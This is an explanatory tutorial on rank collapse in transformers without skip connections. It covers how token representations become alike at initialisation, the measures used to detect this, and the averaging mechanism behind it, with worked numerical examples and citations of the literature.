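# Rank collapse in transformers without skip connections: how signals propagate at initialisation

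## What a transformer without skip connections is, and what can go wrong in it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text or an image cut into patches, by passing one vector per element through a stack of similar layers. Almost every transformer in use has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If they are removed and the rest of the design is unchanged, the untrained network tends to turn all the vectors of a sequence into nearly the same vector within a few layers. Researchers call this failure rank collapse. Training then starts with only the differences between the vectors that remain.

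By the end, a reader should be able to use the initial weights of a transformer without skip connections to predict how similar its token representations will become, and check the prediction by measurement. They should also be able to work out which gradients don't vanish, run a fair training test, and choose a fix.

### The transformer block

A text enters the network as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table of trained weights assigns each token a vector with $d$ entries. In Llama 3 70B, an open language model, $d$ is 8,192 (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). The vectors of $n$ tokens form the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$. Row $i$ is the token representation of token $i$, and each layer replaces $X$ with a new matrix of the same shape.

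Self-attention is the only part of the block that moves information from one token to another. It multiplies $X$ by three weight matrices to get queries $Q = XW^Q$, keys $K = XW^K$ and values $V = XW^V$. The inner product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is the attention score for that pair, where $d_k$ is the length of a query. The division is there for a statistical reason: if the entries of two vectors are independent with mean zero and variance one, their inner product has variance $d_k$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to one. A softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by the row's sum. The result is the attention matrix:

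$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The entries of $A$ are non-negative and each row sums to one, so row $i$ of $AV$ is a weighted average of the value vectors. An output projection $W^O$ maps these averages back to the width of $X$. Most models run several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices. They then concatenate the results and apply one output projection, which is equivalent to summing the heads' separate contributions.

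For a single head, and leaving normalisation aside, the attention layer without its skip connection computes

$$X_{\ell+1} = A_\ell X_\ell W^V_\ell W^O_\ell,$$

and the same layer with its skip connection computes

$$X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + A_\ell X_\ell W^V_\ell W^O_\ell.$$

In both lines the attention matrix multiplies from the left and mixes tokens, while the weights multiply from the right and apply the same linear map to every token.

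The attention layer is followed by a feed-forward layer, a small network that transforms each token representation separately and also has a skip connection around it. Layer normalisation rescales each token representation by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. RMS normalisation, a variant that needs less computation, only divides by the root mean square. Pre-norm designs normalise the input of each sublayer, while post-norm designs normalise after the skip connection has been added. Language models that predict the next token also apply a causal mask, which sets each token's attention weights on later tokens to zero and so makes $A$ lower triangular.

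He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, write the pre-norm attention layer with two dials,

$$X_{\ell+1} = \alpha X_\ell + \beta\, \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{Norm}(X_\ell)),$$

where MHA stands for attention with all its heads. The standard transformer has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ throughout gives a skipless transformer. A vanilla transformer, in their usage, is a skipless transformer that also lacks normalisation layers (other authors use "vanilla" for the ordinary design, skip connections included). Much of the theory concerns something simpler still, the attention-only network, which has no feed-forward layers.

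### Why the untrained network is worth studying

Before training, practitioners fill the weight matrices with random numbers, mostly drawn from a normal or truncated normal distribution, as *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) notes. In the common "Xavier" and "He" schemes, the entries are independent with mean zero, and for a square $d \times d$ matrix the usual variance is $1/d$. With that variance, multiplying a vector by the matrix leaves its expected squared length unchanged.

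Training then repeatedly computes the error on some examples and its gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The random weights determine the first gradients, and a weight whose gradient is close to zero at that point barely moves. Random networks are also easier to analyse, because in a wide layer the contributions of thousands of independent weights average out and the layer's overall behaviour becomes almost deterministic.

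This line of analysis began with fully connected networks, in which each layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) tracked the correlation $c$ between two inputs through the layers of a random network. Identical inputs stay identical, so $c = 1$ is always a fixed point. Whether nearby inputs converge to it depends on the slope of the layer-to-layer map there, $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2]$, where $\sigma_w^2$ sets the variance of the weights, $q^*$ is the mean squared entry at which the vectors settle and $z$ is a standard normal variable. Inputs merge when $\chi_1 < 1$, the ordered phase, and nearby inputs separate when $\chi_1 > 1$, the chaotic phase. Vector lengths typically settled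 within 4 layers, and correlations settled in about 20. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that the correlation approaches its limit as $e^{-\ell/\xi_c}$, where $\ell$ is the layer number and $\xi_c$ is a depth scale set by the initial variances. They also showed that gradients vanish with depth in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two image datasets and found them trainable up to a depth of roughly $6\xi_c$, though they could not explain the factor of 6. On the boundary between the phases $\xi_c$ is infinite, so very deep networks can be trained if they are initialised near it.

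The term for this is signal propagation. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that the early papers never define the phrase, and that no meaningful definition would tie it to the correlation of inputs. This seems a fair criticism of the term, but it weakens the depth-scale result less, because that result concerns measured correlations and training accuracy. Later, He and colleagues defined signal propagation as the transmission of geometric information, meaning sizes and angles, through the layers of a network.

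In a transformer, the relevant similarity is between the tokens of one sequence rather than between two separate inputs. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) stress this change in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* when they borrow the older tools. The mathematics is also harder. In a fully connected network, one can follow a pair of inputs and ignore all others. An attention layer builds each output from every token it can draw on, so the similarity of any two tokens after the layer depends on the similarities of all of them before it. This recursion does not break down into smaller ones, as He and colleagues point out.

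### Rank collapse and its neighbours

The table shows the cosine between two tokens that start as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and pass repeatedly through the same layer. The attention matrix gives each token weight 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other, and the value and output matrices are the identity. The cosine is 0 when the two vectors are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

| Layers | Token 1, no skip | Token 2, no skip | Cosine, no skip | Cosine, with skip |
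|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 | 0.77 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 | 0.91 |

Without the skip connection, the gap between the tokens shrinks to a fifth of its size at every layer. With it, the gap grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, but the part the tokens share doubles, so the angle between them still shrinks, though more slowly. If the tokens become identical, the matrix that holds them as rows has rank one, hence the name rank collapse. The network then gives the same output at every position, regardless of how the tokens differed at the start.

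The toy model keeps its attention weights fixed, but a real layer recomputes them from the tokens, which makes the collapse worse. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that in an attention-only network without skip connections, given a bound on the weights, the differences between tokens vanish doubly exponentially with depth. Noci and colleagues added that ordinary skip connections slow this loss but do not rule it out in the limit of infinite depth. According to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), they observed a token correlation of about 1 after 12 layers at initialisation.

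The vectors can also grow or shrink with depth until the arithmetic fails. Attention can average too little as well. If the initial query and key weights are too large, each token gives nearly all its attention to a few others, determined by the random weights. In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) study this failure, called entropy collapse, together with rank collapse, and find that a 60-layer language model initialised in either state fails to train.

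Training may not separate tokens that have collapsed at initialisation. Under full collapse, the gradients of the query and key weights vanish, because changing the attention weights does not change an average of identical vectors. Noci and colleagues consider the possibility that if the first layers have not collapsed, their gradients are not zero and a few training steps might restore the layers above. In their experiments, however, deeper networks had more difficulty escaping collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026) followed networks of 12 and 24 layers that had collapsed during training after the experimenters weakened their skip connections. In all eight cases, the rank had not recovered after 4,000 further training steps, and attention stayed close to uniform. Extra penalty terms in the training objective did not help either. Because these networks collapsed during training, the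 results support the concern about collapse at initialisation only by analogy.

### Why anyone removes the skip connections

For most purposes, it makes sense to keep the skip connections. One reason to remove them is to test a popular explanation of why they help, which is that they preserve signals through depth. He et al. reason that if this explanation is right, a network that preserves signals by some other means should train without skip connections, and that success might also lead to better or more efficient designs.

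Another reason is the suspicion that skip connections make deep networks behave like shallow ones. This idea goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks. Data can pass through each block or around it, so a network of $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ paths of different lengths. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. Deleting a single block from the trained network usually had no noticeable effect, but deleting any layer from a comparison network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. *On residual network depth* (2025) continues the effort to formalise this picture. Dong and colleagues applied it to attention, arguing that because long paths through attention layers collapse, a network with skip connections must rely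 on the short ones.

Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting the Skip*, see this as a drawback, because depth is supposed to let a network build abstract features out of simpler ones, layer by layer, and skip connections keep feeding the simple ones back in. Measurements on language models partly fit this account. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contribute much less than those in the first half. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked at Qwen-2.5 models of 28 to 64 layers and found that the share of effective layers stays roughly stable as models grow. That share is mostly between 56 and 75 per cent if judged by when layers stop erasing features and start strengthening them, but mostly above 75 per cent, and often above 90, if judged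 by when the model's prediction settles. These measurements don't include a skipless transformer for comparison, so they show that depth goes unused in networks with skip connections, but not that the skip connections cause it.

A more direct comparison comes from image generation. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, removed the skip connections from the encoder of an image generator, the part that extracts features from a noisy picture. Written out, an encoder with skip connections produces

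$$H_0 + f_1(H_0) + f_2\big(H_0 + f_1(H_0)\big) + \dots,$$

so the raw input $H_0$ sits inside the input of every later block. The skipless encoder gave better images at equal depth, and adding the same new initialisation and output stage to an encoder that kept its skip connections did not produce the gain. Still, the new output stage adds up the features from all depths before passing them on, so the generator as a whole keeps its access to shallow features. The case is against mixing them in at every block.

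*DuoJEPA* (2026) trains a single layer to translate between the vector spaces of an image model and a text model. With skip connections in that layer, the two models could satisfy the training objective by making their vector spaces so similar that the layer only had to copy its input. *DuoJEPA* removes the skip connections from the layer to prevent this.

Engineers had already trained deep convolutional networks for image recognition without skip connections, by choosing the initial weights and nonlinear functions carefully. Those methods do not carry over directly to transformers, because they track inputs in pairs, which attention does not allow. Zhang and Martens (2026), in *Orthogonal Self-Attention*, attribute the difficulty to softmax attention itself, whose output is always an average.

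## How to measure whether tokens have become alike

The matrices in an untrained transformer are random and almost always have full rank, so computing the rank of $X$ will not reveal rank collapse. Every definition of rank collapse therefore uses a smooth substitute for rank, as Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap*. Researchers use several substitutes, which can give completely different results on the same set of tokens.

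### Three states under one name

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. In the strictest sense all rows are identical, $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $x$ the common token. Dong and colleagues proved convergence to this state. In a weaker sense the rows are only parallel, $X = ux^\top$, where the column $u$ gives each token its own length. Both matrices have rank one. *Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing* (Roth, 2024) separates the two for graph neural networks, which average each node with its neighbours much as attention averages tokens. It reserves "over-smoothing" for rows that agree (up to a known scaling by node) and uses "rank collapse" for any rank-one limit of $X/\|X\|$. In a transformer this distinction may disappear, because a normalisation layer gives parallel tokens the same length, which makes them identical if they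 point the same way.

In the loosest sense, tokens have become alike when $X$ still has many directions but a few of them account for most of its size. Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, argue for this sense because the accuracy of graph networks drops well before their node vectors become identical. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports an intermediate case in GPT-2 Medium, where a group of tokens had a mutual cosine of 1 although not all tokens had aligned.

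### The measures

Token spread is what remains of $X$ after subtracting the single row that fits all tokens best:

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top, \qquad x = \arg\min_x \|X - \mathbf{1}x^\top\|.$$

The absolute spread is $\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|$ and the relative spread is $\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|/\|X\|$. With the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, the $x$ that minimises the spread is the mean token $\bar x$. Dong and colleagues instead use $\sqrt{\|\cdot\|_1\|\cdot\|_\infty}$, which combines the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute entries. This is not a norm, because it violates the triangle inequality, and its value changes when the coordinate axes rotate, even though rotation preserves all angles and distances between tokens. It is the right choice for checking their bounds on the spread, but the Frobenius version is easier to interpret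 for most other purposes.

Noci and colleagues measure angles instead. For tokens $i$ and $j$ they define the correlation

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle X_i, X_j\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|X_i\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|X_j\|^2}}$$

with expectations over the random weights, and average it over all $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. In a single network one drops the expectations and gets the mean cosine $\bar c$.

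The kernel matrix keeps every pair separate. He and colleagues write it as $\Sigma = XX^\top/d$ and normalise it to

$$\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)^{-1/2},$$

whose entries are the cosines. Drawn as a heat map at several depths, it turns one uniform colour as the tokens align. The diagonal of the original $\Sigma$ holds the squared token lengths divided by $d$, so it also shows whether representations are growing or shrinking.

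Stable rank uses the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ of a matrix $M$:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}.$$

Nait Saada and colleagues apply the stable rank to the kernel matrix $XX^\top$, and prove their theorems for that version. Others apply it to $X$. The choice makes a large difference because the singular values of $XX^\top$ are the squares of those of $X$, so the kernel version uses the fourth powers of the singular values of $X$ and always lies closer to 1. Zhang and colleagues call this ratio the "numerical rank" and use "stable rank" for $(\sum_i s_i)^2/\sum_i s_i^2$. The effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k)$ with $p_k = s_k/\sum_i s_i$, gives small singular values much more weight.

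When all tokens have unit length, the mean cosine fixes the relative Frobenius spread:

$$\left(\frac{\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|_F}{\|X\|_F}\right)^2 = \left(1-\frac1n\right)(1-\bar c).$$

A mean cosine of 0.99 thus still leaves a relative spread of about 0.1. *KiteNorm* (2026) uses the average correlation rather than other collapse metrics, which it finds behave similarly in practice. Spread and cosine should behave similarly wherever normalisation keeps token lengths nearly equal, but the formula does not guarantee the same for stable rank.

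### One set of tokens, every measure

Take 1,000 tokens of unit length, each pair at cosine 0.37, in a space of at least 1,000 dimensions. The angle between any two is about 68 degrees. Leaving out the factor $1/d$, which affects no ratio, the kernel matrix is

$$XX^\top = 0.63\,I + 0.37\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

The column of ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $0.63 + 1000 \times 0.37 = 370.63$, and every direction at right angles to it has eigenvalue 0.63, which therefore occurs 999 times. The rest follows:

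- The squared Frobenius norm of $X$ is 1,000, so $\mathrm{sr}(X) = 1000/370.63 \approx 2.70$.
- For the kernel matrix, $\mathrm{sr}(XX^\top) = 1 + 999 \times 0.63^2/370.63^2 \approx 1.003$.
- The squared spread is $999 \times 0.63 = 629.4$, which gives an absolute spread of 25.1 and a relative spread of $\sqrt{0.6294} \approx 0.79$.

| Measure | Identical tokens | The example | Tokens at right angles |
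|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Absolute spread (Frobenius) | 0 | 25.1 | 31.6 |
| Relative spread (Frobenius) | 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Stable rank of the kernel matrix | 1 | 1.003 | 1,000 |
| Stable rank of $X$ | 1 | 2.70 | 1,000 |
| Effective rank of $X$ | 1 | 949 | 1,000 |
| Stable rank of $X$ minus the mean token | undefined | 999 | 999 |

Any two of these tokens lie 1.12 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular tokens, and subtracting the mean token leaves them almost exactly perpendicular. The stable rank of the kernel matrix nevertheless indicates complete collapse, because it squares the eigenvalues. The leading direction carries 37 per cent of the squared size of $X$, and squaring the eigenvalues raises that share to 99.7 per cent. The formula that Zhang and colleagues call stable rank would give about 660 for the same $X$.

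Sequence length matters too. For tokens with a common cosine $c$,

$$\mathrm{sr}(XX^\top) = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(1-c)^2}{(1+(n-1)c)^2},$$

which tends to 1 as $n$ grows for any fixed $c$ above zero. With ten tokens at cosine 0.37 it is 1.19. Comparisons between networks therefore need the same number of tokens.

A low stable rank need not prevent training, either. He and colleagues aim for a common cosine of 0.8 at the last block in one of their skipless designs that does train, ignoring the effect of the feed-forward layers. For 100 tokens, this target gives a kernel stable rank of 1.0006. This is one reason to use the relative spread or the cosines as the main measure and stable rank as a supplement.

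### Taking the measurement

Both orthonormal vectors and real text are worth testing as inputs. Orthonormal vectors, which require $n \le d$, match the assumptions of much of the theory and start every measure at its uncollapsed value. Real text is what the network will receive in practice. Nait Saada and colleagues used both, as well as real sequences with their word embeddings replaced by random ones. Dong and colleagues ran 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through three language models and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the relative spread at each layer.

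Real text repeats tokens, and two copies of a token have cosine 1 before the first layer. He and colleagues put the fraction of repeated pairs at about 0.008 for text cut into word fragments and about 0.05 for text cut into single characters. Other vectors shared between tokens can raise the input correlation more than repetition does. For a BERT-style model with 256 tokens, *Transformers Get Stable* reports a predicted input correlation of 0.227 and an observed one of 0.221. Repetition cannot explain most of this, because under Zipf's law, by which the $k$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, two random draws from that model's vocabulary of 32,000 match only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The main cause must be the segment embedding, which is one of two vectors that the model adds to each token to mark which sentence it belongs to.

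Stable rank is far more sensitive to repeated tokens than mean cosine is. In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) show that token frequencies limit the stable rank of a transformer's representations at initialisation, whatever the width or sequence length. If different tokens have orthonormal embeddings, the stable rank of the input $X$ is one divided by the frequency of the most common token. For a long text that follows Zipf's law with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the stable rank is about 11 for $X$ and 1.64 for the kernel matrix, although the mean cosine is only 0.014. These low stable ranks come from the input, but a plot that starts at layer 1 would make them look like an effect of the network.

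A plot of cosine similarity by layer should start with the input as layer 0 and show the average over only those pairs of positions that hold different tokens. Without a causal mask or positional information, copies of the same token remain identical at every depth because they start with the same vector and compute the same attention weights.

The natural place to measure similarity within a block is after each sublayer, because a single measurement per block would combine the effects of attention and the feed-forward layer. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026), which models the kernel matrix with a single common cosine as in the example above, finds that at initialisation causal attention raises similarity at every layer and the feed-forward layer lowers it slightly. *KiteNorm* measures after each sublayer, just after the skip connection has been added. In a skipless transformer,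 the equivalent point is the sublayer's output, before the next normalisation. Measurements taken before and after normalisation should be plotted separately, because RMS normalisation changes token lengths but not cosines, while layer normalisation can change both.

Noci and colleagues' correlation is an average over many random draws of the weights, and a single network is only one draw, so estimating it takes several seeds. Roth averaged over 50 seeds, and Nait Saada and colleagues averaged over 5 runs for one of their stable-rank plots. Five seeds are probably enough for a wide network if their curves nearly coincide, but narrow networks need more. Keeping the inputs fixed while changing the seed avoids mistaking variation between texts for variation between networks.

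A plot of the relative spread and $1-\bar c$ against layer number should use a logarithmic vertical axis, because cosines of 0.99 and 0.9999 look the same on an ordinary one. A straight line then means that the spread shrinks by a constant factor per layer, and a line that bends downwards means faster collapse. The results should also include the mean token length and a measure of how the cosines are distributed. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) reports the cosines' 95th percentile and standard deviation, which would reveal a small aligned group that the mean hides. The arithmetic needs at least 32-bit precision, because in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next value below 1 is about 0.996.

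### Common misreadings

Absolute spread depends on the scale of the vectors, so it can suggest collapse where there is none or hide collapse that is happening. Suppose each token attends only to itself and the value and output weights together halve every vector. After ten layers the absolute spread has fallen to about a thousandth of its starting value, but no angle has changed. In the two-token example of the previous section, averaging cuts the gap to a fifth of its size in each layer. If the weights also multiplied every vector by 6, the gap would grow by a factor of 1.2 per layer while the cosine still approached 1. Roth describes both errors in work on graph networks, and Zhang and colleagues contend that small initial weights alone caused the decay in most studies that report a decay of absolute measures. Relative spread, cosines and the rank measures don't change when every vector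 is scaled by the same factor.

**A large shared mean** drives the stable rank to 1.003 in the worked example. *Force without transmission* avoids this by subtracting the mean token first, and counts a network as collapsed when the stable rank of the remainder in the last block falls below 1.5. This version measures the shape of the differences between tokens but not their size, so a thousand tokens with every pair at cosine 0.9999 would still score 999. It should always be reported with the relative spread.

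Crossing such a threshold doesn't identify the cause either. In the same experiments, a burst of training at 16 times the normal learning rate also pushed the rank below 1.5. All eight of those networks recovered their rank without treatment, unlike the networks that collapsed because of weakened skip connections, but their loss stayed 0.86 to 1.04 nats above that of copies trained without the burst.

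**Loss of rank without mixing.** Nait Saada and colleagues found that stable rank falls with depth even when the attention matrix is the identity and tokens therefore exchange no information. This happens because repeated multiplication by random value matrices stretches some directions more than others. With enough layers, the tokens end up along one line, but some point in opposite directions. Their cosines are then $1$ or $-1$, which can average to zero. The mean squared cosine still detects the alignment because squaring removes the sign.

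**Collapse at late positions only.** Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, while later ones average over many. With orthonormal inputs and one layer in which each token gives equal weight to itself and all earlier tokens, the cosine between positions $i<j$ is $\sqrt{i/j}$. This is 0.71 for positions 1 and 2, but 0.9995 for positions 999 and 1,000. The mean over all pairs is about 0.67, which describes neither end of the sequence. Token lengths fall as $1/\sqrt{i}$, so the first ten of 1,000 tokens account for 39 per cent of the squared size of $X$ and dominate any spread computed from unnormalised rows. Rescaling every token to unit length removes that weighting, and the heat map of the normalised kernel matrix shows where in the sequence the tokens have become alike.

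## Why stacked attention averages tokens together

The attention matrix replaces every token with a weighted average of tokens, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If the values in some coordinate range from −1 to 3, every token's value in that coordinate will still be between −1 and 3 after averaging.

The range also shrinks if every token gets some weight. Suppose each of the $n$ weights in every row is at least $\varepsilon$. Each row then splits into an equal share of $\varepsilon$ for every token and a remainder with total weight $1-n\varepsilon$. The equal shares add the same amount to every token's output, so they create no differences. After the layer, two tokens can therefore differ by at most $1-n\varepsilon$ times the old range. In the two-token example of the first section, the smallest weight was 0.4, so this factor is $1 - 2\times 0.4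 = 0.2$, exactly the factor by which the gap shrank at each layer.

If the scores in a row differ by at most $s$, the smallest softmax weight is at least $e^{-s}/n$, and the range shrinks to at most $1-e^{-s}$ of its size. For $s=1$ that is a factor of 0.63 per layer, which leaves at most about 1 per cent of the range after ten layers. For $s=10$ the factor is 0.99995, so the bound guarantees almost no shrinkage. Geometric convergence therefore needs a limit on the score differences that holds at every layer. Positive weights alone aren't enough, because they could approach zero so quickly that the shrinking stops.

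Writing $W_\ell = W^V_\ell W^O_\ell$ for the combined value and output weights, a stack of $L$ single-head layers without skip connections computes

$$X_L = (A_L \cdots A_1)\, X_0\, (W_1 \cdots W_L).$$

If the score differences stay bounded, the product on the left converges geometrically to a matrix with identical rows, $\mathbf{1}\pi^\top$, where $\pi$ gives each input token's share of the final average. The weights on the right act on every token in the same way, so they cannot separate tokens that have become equal, but they can enlarge or shrink remaining differences relative to what the tokens share. For example, if two tokens agree in one coordinate and differ in another, weights that enlarge only the second make the tokens less alike.

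### Attention as a low-pass filter

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the same process in terms of signal processing. It treats each column of $X$ as a signal along the sequence and uses a Fourier transform to split it into a constant part and a varying part. The constant part is the mean token repeated $n$ times, and the Frobenius norm of the varying part is the token spread.

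In their definition, a matrix is a low-pass filter if applying it repeatedly drives the ratio of a signal's varying part to its constant part to zero. They prove that every softmax attention matrix is one, using the Perron–Frobenius theorem, by which a matrix of positive entries has a single largest eigenvalue. Because the rows of $A$ sum to one, that eigenvalue is 1 and its eigenvector is the column of ones. All other eigenvalues have absolute value below 1, so their contributions shrink to zero under repeated multiplication. Their result fails for a signal that has no constant part at any depth, such as $(1,-1)$ when each of two tokens gives weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. Real inputs almost never meet this condition exactly.

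The theorem treats every frequency except the constant one alike, so "low-pass" here does not imply that slow variation along a text outlasts fast variation. For networks whose attention matrix changes from layer to layer, Wang and colleagues prove that the product of any $L$ attention matrices is itself a low-pass filter. This means that tokens would merge if the same block of $L$ layers were repeated indefinitely, but not that they must merge in an ever-deeper stack of different matrices.

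Their bound on the speed of smoothing says less than it seems to. If $\alpha$ is the largest absolute attention score, one layer multiplies the spread by at most

$$\|W^V\|_2\sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}.$$

The square root is never below 1, so the bound can guarantee a decrease only if the value weights shrink every vector, which would reduce the absolute spread even without averaging. With 128 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, the square root is 2.65. A large square random matrix with entries of variance $1/d$ has a spectral norm (its largest singular value) of about 2, so the bound allows the spread to grow more than fivefold. When $\alpha = 0$, attention is uniform and the true spread after the layer is zero, but the bound still allows a spread of $\|W^V\|_2$ times the old one.

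Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the skip connections from a trained 12-layer image model, DeiT-S. The part of the signal that varies between tokens then fell roughly exponentially with depth. They plotted its absolute size, so the value weights may account for some of the fall.

Wang and colleagues attribute both rank collapse and oversmoothing in graph neural networks to an averaging matrix whose leading eigenvector never changes. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) also treats self-attention as a filter on a graph and extends the term oversmoothing to transformers. *ParaFormer* (2025) defines a smoothing rate for attention from the ratio of the varying part before a layer to the varying part after it. It reports that transformers for graph data lose accuracy through oversmoothing as they get deeper.

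The analogy is inexact because attention computes new averaging weights from the tokens at each layer, while a standard graph network takes its weights from the graph and keeps them the same at every layer. Recomputing the weights can make the collapse much faster.

### Why attention flattens as tokens merge

Attention can give one token more weight than another only if their keys differ. As tokens become more alike, their scores do too, so the attention weights move closer to uniform and the next layer averages the tokens more evenly.

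Two tokens are enough to see this. The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers discussed here. Let the tokens be $(1,\delta)$ and $(1,-\delta)$, let the score of a pair be the product of their second coordinates, and let the value and output weights be the identity. Each token has a score of $\delta^2$ with itself and $-\delta^2$ with the other. Its weight on itself is then

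$$w = \frac{e^{\delta^2}}{e^{\delta^2}+e^{-\delta^2}},$$

and its second coordinate changes from $\delta$ to $w\delta - (1-w)\delta = \delta\tanh(\delta^2)$, with the sign reversed for the other token. The first coordinate stays at 1. For small $\delta$ the hyperbolic tangent is close to its argument, so the new value is about $\delta^3$.

The table shows $\delta$ through four layers. In the "frozen" column, every layer reuses the first layer's attention matrix. In the last two columns, the value weights also double the second coordinate.

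| Layers | Recomputed attention | Frozen attention | Doubled, from 0.7 | Doubled, from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 0.904 |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.580 | 0.488 | 1.217 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.442 | 0.228 | 2.196 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.336 | 0.024 | 4.390 |

With frozen attention, a third of the difference survives four layers. With recomputed attention, hardly any does.

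Doubling the second coordinate changes the update to $2\delta\tanh(\delta^2)$. The difference then stays constant if $\tanh(\delta^2)=\tfrac12$, which gives $\delta\approx 0.74$. Tokens collapse if they start closer together than this and separate if they start further apart. As tokens separate, their scores grow and each soon attends almost entirely to itself, so the averaging has less and less effect. In the column that starts at 0.8, the attention matrices alone, without the doubling, would preserve about 34 per cent of the original difference however many layers followed. Every weight in these matrices is positive, but their product never converges to a matrix with identical rows.

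Avoiding rank collapse this way relies on very concentrated attention, which is itself a problem. For random weights, Giorlandino and Goldt also find a sharp boundary between near-uniform and concentrated attention, whose position depends on the scale of the query and key weights.

### The cubic bound

The rate $\delta^3$ is not peculiar to two tokens. Dong and colleagues derive a cubic bound for any number of them, starting from a split of the representations into a shared row and a remainder, $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$. With $W^{QK} = W^Q W^{K\top}$, the matrix of attention scores is

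$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}(\mathbf{1}x^\top + R)\,W^{QK}\,(\mathbf{1}x^\top + R)^\top.$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two of them, $\mathbf{1}x^\top W^{QK}x\mathbf{1}^\top$ and $RW^{QK}x\mathbf{1}^\top$, are constant along each row. A softmax ignores them, because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged. The term $\mathbf{1}x^\top W^{QK}R^\top$ varies along a row but is the same in every row. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and calling it $\mathbf{1}r^\top$ leaves

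$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{1}r^\top + E), \qquad E = \frac{R\,W^{QK}R^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

If $E$ were zero, every row of $A$ would equal $q^\top = \mathrm{softmax}(r^\top)$, every token would receive the same average, and the collapse would be complete after one layer. Only $E$ can make tokens attend differently, and it contains $R$ twice as a factor, so halving the differences between tokens cuts $E$ to a quarter.

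The output before the value weights is $AX = \mathbf{1}x^\top + AR$. Subtracting the row that all tokens share, $x^\top + q^\top R$, leaves $(A - \mathbf{1}q^\top)R$. For small $E$, the first factor is proportional to $E$ and hence to the square of the spread. The second factor is $R$ itself, which makes the product cubic. In the composite measure described in the previous section, Dong and colleagues state the result for one layer as

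$$\|\mathrm{res}(X')\|_{1,\infty} \le \frac{4\,\|W^{QK}\|_1\,\|W^V\|_{1,\infty}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\;\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|_{1,\infty}^3.$$

Wang and colleagues found that the published proof needs the entries of $E$ within a row to differ by at most 1, an assumption that the original paper left out and its authors confirmed when asked. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* states the condition with a limit of 1.256, the largest $x$ for which $e^x \le 1+2x$. Wang and colleagues also gave a counterexample to one of the proof's inequalities between norms, in which the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. *On the Role of Hidden States* repeats that inequality in its own proof.

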